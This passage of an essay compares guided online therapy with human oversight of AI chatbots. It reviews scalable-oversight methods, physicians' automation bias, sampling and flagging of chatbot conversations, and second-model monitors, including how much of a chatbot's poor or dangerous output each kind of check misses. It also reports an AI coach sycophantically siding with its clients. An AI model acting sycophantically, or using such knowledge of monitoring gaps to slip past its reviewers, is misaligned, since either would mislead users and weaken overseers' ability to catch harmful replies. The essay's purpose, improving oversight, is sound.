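Letting the other 1,589 people use the program adds about 150 responders, far more than any change in how the service uses its guides would add. A service that treats people only with a guide therefore needs a strong reason to turn the others away. The advantage of wider access might be smaller outside trials, since people who download an app on their own tend to drop out sooner than trial participants. But even if the software kept only 30% of the benefit seen in trials, giving it to all 2,000 people would still produce more responders than guiding only 411.

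Supporters of more intensive care can reply that counting responders treats every recovery as equally urgent. The 411 might be the most severely depressed applicants, who gain the most from a guide and have the most to lose if treatment fails. A service that admits 2,000 people must also notice when any of them is in danger, and the table includes no hours for that.

However, waiting also adds to costs. Scimex's *Cognitive behavioural therapy over the internet could be a more cost-effective way* describes an analysis by Ana Catarino and colleagues of 27,540 patients with depression or anxiety. The time from referral to the end of treatment was one of the main influences on cost, and internet-delivered CBT allowed patients to start sooner. If someone with depression would have to wait six months for an excellent guide, a simpler program might help them recover sooner.

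One early call would match weekly guidance for 411 people if it produced about 18 extra responders among 2,000, which requires an effect size (g) of only 0.025. A trial would need about 25,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. There is some evidence that early contact increases use of a program. In *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions*, depressed students who attended a 90-minute orientation in person used a mindfulness app more than those who received only the app. Adding an ongoing peer group did not significantly increase use further. But interviews had no effect on symptoms in Bur and colleagues' depression trial, so greater use may not be enough to reduce symptoms.

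Stepped care is meant to reserve guides for people who would not recover without one. About 29 of every 100 users in the example respond to automated support alone. If the service could identify all of them and assign guides only to the others, the same guide hours would produce about 25 extra responders instead of 18. This is the best case, because it assumes that the service chooses people without error and that a guide who starts halfway through is as effective as one who starts at the beginning.

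In a stepped-care trial by March and colleagues, included in Brunner and colleagues' review, anxious children and teenagers all did the first five of ten sessions alone and then completed an assessment. Those who had improved carried on alone, while the others received emails from a therapist and a 30-minute phone call. The review's three stepped-care studies reported between 180 and 412 minutes of support per patient, above the median for all programs. These figures may overstate the time stepped care requires, because when a study compared two levels of support, the review used the time for the more intensive one.

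The weak point of stepped care is the assessment in the middle. If Ines stops answering questionnaires because she feels hopeless, the service may not know that she needs a guide. It would have to contact people who stop responding, even though some of them have recovered. Someone with severe depression may also wait several weeks for help. A service could reduce both problems by giving people with high starting scores a guide immediately and phoning anyone who misses the assessment, but both measures would use staff hours meant for people who are not improving.

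Researchers could compare weekly guidance, early calls and stepped care by giving each the same number of staff hours instead of the same number of patients. They would randomise whole clinics to one of the three and measure symptoms in everyone who applied, including people still waiting. An ordinary trial leaves out the people still waiting, so it can show that guided users do better but not whether the clinic helped more people.

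## What this evidence says about supervising AI at scale

A service with more conversations than its clinicians can read faces a small version of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI with human effort that grows more slowly than the AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to train AI well with only limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked how people can supervise systems that may surpass them at most of the skills a task requires.

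The first definition is about the amount of work and the second about its difficulty. A clinician can usually tell whether a reply to Ines is poor but has no time to read every reply. An engineer may have time to read all of an AI's code and still not understand it well enough to find the flaw.

Most proposed methods for supervising AI address the difficulty of judging its work. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems, in a chain that ends with human judgement. Process supervision checks each step of an AI's reasoning instead of only the answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that process supervision works well in mathematics, where each step is right or wrong, but considers it too early to rank the three methods for AI that acts on its own. *Automated alignment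 is harder than you think* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether such methods work on research tasks that people find hard to judge. Therapy is hard to judge in a similar way, because there is no answer key for when to comfort someone and when to challenge them.

*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, and no literature on scaling human review to large volumes of AI output. Trials of psychological support vary how much scarce human attention people get, so they might seem to fill part of that gap.

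### The analogy, premise by premise

The argument from psychological support is that human attention is scarce and most cases need little of it, so services should use it where it changes the outcome. The same would then apply to people who supervise AI.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians, use between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months. If a clinician spent five minutes reading each one, that would take about 29,400 hours, or 23 people reading for 30 hours a week over the same period. This would be expensive but not impossible for a company of that size. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the hours alone would rule out reading everything. The paper's better argument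 against reading everything is that people lose concentration. It cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

The second premise is true of both guides and reviewers, but in different ways. People without a guide do only slightly worse on average. Most conversations that no one reviews also turn out fine, and Therabot's staff corrected only about one reply in 2,100. But removing guides leaves many people slightly worse off, while removing reviewers doesn't affect nearly everyone and may seriously harm a few. A small average effect on symptoms can therefore justify doing without a guide, but not without a reviewer.

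A service has to know where human attention changes the outcome in order to direct it there. A user's first PHQ-9 score gives a rough indication of how much a guide would help. Reviewers have no similarly simple way to tell which conversations to check, because a dangerous reply can come in the middle of an ordinary one. Review must also improve the result, and several studies of people checking AI suggest that it often doesn't.

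### A guide works on the user and a reviewer on the software

The main objection to the analogy is that a weekly call may keep Ines working on her exercises but does not affect whether a reviewer would notice a bad reply. Trials of guides measured symptoms and completed lessons, so a company cannot use the finding that benefits seem to level off at about 14 minutes a week to decide how many transcripts to read.

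Users are also better at reporting symptoms than at reporting errors. Ines knows that she is sleeping badly and can report it in a weekly questionnaire, but she may not know that the chatbot's advice about sleep was wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that patients can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice.

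Some of an AI's errors please clients, so satisfaction ratings might not reveal them. Clinicians at Grow Therapy noticed that the AI coach tended to take clients' side in their conflicts with other people. Clients who felt vindicated had little reason to complain. The team found that the model's memory of earlier conversation contributed to the problem, because its replies matched clients' point of view more closely as their accounts built up. Engineers reduced the amount of earlier conversation available to the model, and its sycophancy scores improved.

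One fault in a model can reach all its users at once, whereas a coach's mistaken idea about panic attacks reaches only the people that coach supports. It is therefore more efficient to look for repeated faults in software than in the work of individual guides. The chance of finding a fault in a random sample is:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

Here p is the share of conversations with the fault, d is the chance that a reviewer recognises it, and n is the number of conversations in the sample. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 and reviewers always recognise it, they need to review about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding it. If they recognise it only a third of the time, they need about 9,000. The sample needed does not grow with the number of users, and the same is true for estimating an error rate. The work of catching emergencies does grow, because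 each suicidal user has to be found.

### Approving each output

In Illinois, a professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces. This protects patients only if the professional notices the errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 American primary care physicians would do so, in a study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before sending them. Although 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy, the average physician let two-thirds of the faulty ones through, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four.

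Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Training does not reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors, and this group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the difference on them was about 28 points.

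The trial cannot show that bad advice was worse than no advice, because the other physicians received correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice was worse than none, lowering accuracy below its usual level.

Some people defer to AI less than others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the American military academy West Point.

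In these medical experiments, between a fifth and a half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than reviewers of a good chatbot would see. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but they might be harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides evidence against routine deference in practice. In its trial, there was no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not, so the physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments.

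Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a form of approval designed to save time. They used g-AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot that interviews patients without giving them individual medical advice. g-AMIE then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads the drafts later, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, the researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of human clinicians who did the same job. The overseeing physicians didn't know whose work they were reading.

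Physicians spent about 40% less time overseeing g-AMIE than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. But the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When early-career physicians had done the interview, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios. This may be because g-AMIE's diagnoses were the most accurate to begin with, so edits were more likely to make them worse. Independent physicians judged that the overseers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43% of scenarios.

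The physicians did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented, a benefit that ratings of diagnoses may not capture. They had no training for this unfamiliar job and might have done better with practice. On this evidence, approval keeps a licensed person responsible for each decision, but a regulator should not assume that it makes the decisions more accurate.

### When a person and an AI do better together

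*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one study in which AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

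If so, clinicians should review the parts of a chatbot's work that they judge better than the software does, and those parts will probably change as models improve. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, and in most of them people chose from a fixed set of answers. They also measured average performance, but a reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of replies could still be worth having if they stop one that would lead to a death.

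*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers should test whether people get better at working with AI when they have a chance to learn. Learning is particularly hard for reviewers of therapy chatbots, because they rarely find out what happened to a user after they approved a reply.

Tasks that involved creating something had better results than those that involved making decisions, though the gain of 0.19 was not significant on its own. A trial of peer support fits this pattern. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform, to reply to ten posts from people seeking help. Some could ask an AI called HAILEY for suggestions, such as a more sympathetic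 sentence to replace "Don't worry!"

Replies that TalkLife users wrote with AI suggestions scored 1.77 out of 6 for empathy on an automatic scale, compared with 1.48 for replies written without them. Other TalkLife users preferred the assisted replies 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37%. People who said they found it hard to write replies benefited the most. Only 2.6% of participants relied on the AI completely, consulting it for every post and using its suggestions directly.

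In this trial the AI helped correct a person's work, so every reply still took someone's time. This approach is a promising way to get more from untrained supporters, but it doesn't reduce the number of people needed. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether anyone who received such a reply felt better. They tried to exclude posts about suicide and self-harm, but at least one got through because its author had disguised the wording.

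### Reading only some of the output

Keeping a human "in the loop" means having a person approve every output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from "on the loop", where people monitor a system and step in for exceptions, and "over the loop", where they set its goals and review its overall performance.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that even in ordinary medical correspondence, physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used only 19% of the AI-drafted replies. If a person had to approve each chatbot reply, users would also have to wait for it.

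Grow Therapy puts clinicians on the loop. A language model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection weighted towards those that involve safety events, score low or run unusually long. They also read a random sample of conversations the software did not flag. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in low-scoring conversations as in unflagged ones.

That sounds like an efficient filter, but its value depends on how many conversations it flags, which Scult and colleagues do not report. If f is the share of conversations flagged:

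share of poor conversations that are flagged = 4f ÷ (4f + 1 − f)

If the software flags 20% of conversations, it captures half of the poor ones. If it flags 5%, it captures only 17%. The table applies the second case to 350,000 conversations, of which 1% are poor. It assumes that clinicians take five minutes to read each one and recognise a third of the poor ones, as the physicians did with faulty drafts:

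| What clinicians read | Hours | Poor conversations they read | Poor conversations they recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 29,200 | 3,500 | 1,170 |
| The 5% that software flags | 1,460 | 610 | 200 |
| A random 1% | 290 | 35 | 12 |

Reading flagged conversations takes seven hours of work to find one poor conversation, compared with 25 hours for the other two methods, but it leaves more than 80% of the poor conversations unread. A random sample finds few, but it is the only practical way to learn what the flags miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a similar check on AI companies' own research, tracking how many randomly selected AI outputs have defects, how serious the defects are and how long people take to discover them.

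A simulation of errors in American food-aid payments shows how much AI flags can miss. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), 21 jurisdictions met their target when people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, even if the AI caught every error of the types it could detect. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 27, because people found types of error that the AI could not detect.

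A company also can't use its software's accuracy alone to work out how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. Presumably the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance.

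### Letting a second model check first

A second model can check every reply before the user sees it, which no team of clinicians could do for a large chatbot. In g-AMIE, a separate model screened each reply for individual medical advice and rewrote it if necessary. Independent physicians found such advice in 10% of g-AMIE's consultations, compared with 28% of consultations by early-career physicians under the same rule against giving it. At Grow Therapy, a second model reads each message from a client. If it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis numbers and notifies the client's own therapist, who can read the conversation and decides whether to restore access.

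The second model can be wrong too. Clinicians at Grow Therapy found that it was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, and the team adjusted the model's thresholds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors are exposed to the same risks as the AI they monitor. If a chatbot's own safeguards and a second model each miss 10% of dangerous replies, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same replies.

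A checker also needs access to source information. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-drafted financial documents with planted errors. It found none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% when it could look up the original figures once, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. A model checking a therapy chatbot can judge a reply's tone from the conversation alone, but it would need the user's medical record to notice that the chatbot got the user's medication wrong.

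### Lessons that carry over and lessons that don't

Screening before use carries over well to other AI, because one decision can prevent many errors. When Brodeur and colleagues tried AMIE with 100 real patients in Boston, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated the system for them. The equivalent for other AI is to decide in advance which tasks it may do, then add tasks as evidence accumulates.

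That study also shows why researchers should account for staff involvement in any trial of AI, as they should with therapy chatbots. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, though by the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The physician also spoke to each patient straight afterwards and corrected any errors before the patient rated the experience, so the high ratings are partly due to the physician.

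Researchers can randomise oversight as well as guides. Scult and colleagues had no comparison group, and Grow Therapy employs three of the five authors, so their account shows that clinicians found and corrected faults but not that clients were safer. For work that can wait for approval, Vedadi and colleagues used a less demanding design than randomising reviewers. They kept the unedited version of each draft and had independent physicians rate it alongside the version edited by the overseeing physician. The difference between the ratings measures what the overseer added.

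Measuring what reviewers miss is equally important. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, including its timing and the ways it fails. Mixing in cases with known answers would measure misses in transcripts as well as in alerts. A company should compare the result with ordinary care, which is far from perfect. According to *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026), supervisors of human therapists often review cases in weekly meetings, and an urgent case may wait 72 hours.

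Several of the savings that work for guides would be risky for reviewers. Trained laypeople seem to guide users about as well as clinicians, but the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. On-demand support may be enough for some users of an online program, but a service cannot rely on users to report errors they don't recognise. A coach can call less often once Ines has settled into a routine, but a reviewer may have to start again whenever the developer updates the model.

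Studies of psychological support also provide little evidence about supervising AI that is more capable than its overseers, because reviewers in most of them were looking for errors a competent clinician could recognise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. If physicians miss two-thirds of the errors in routine messages to patients, reviewers may well miss a larger share in work they only partly understand.
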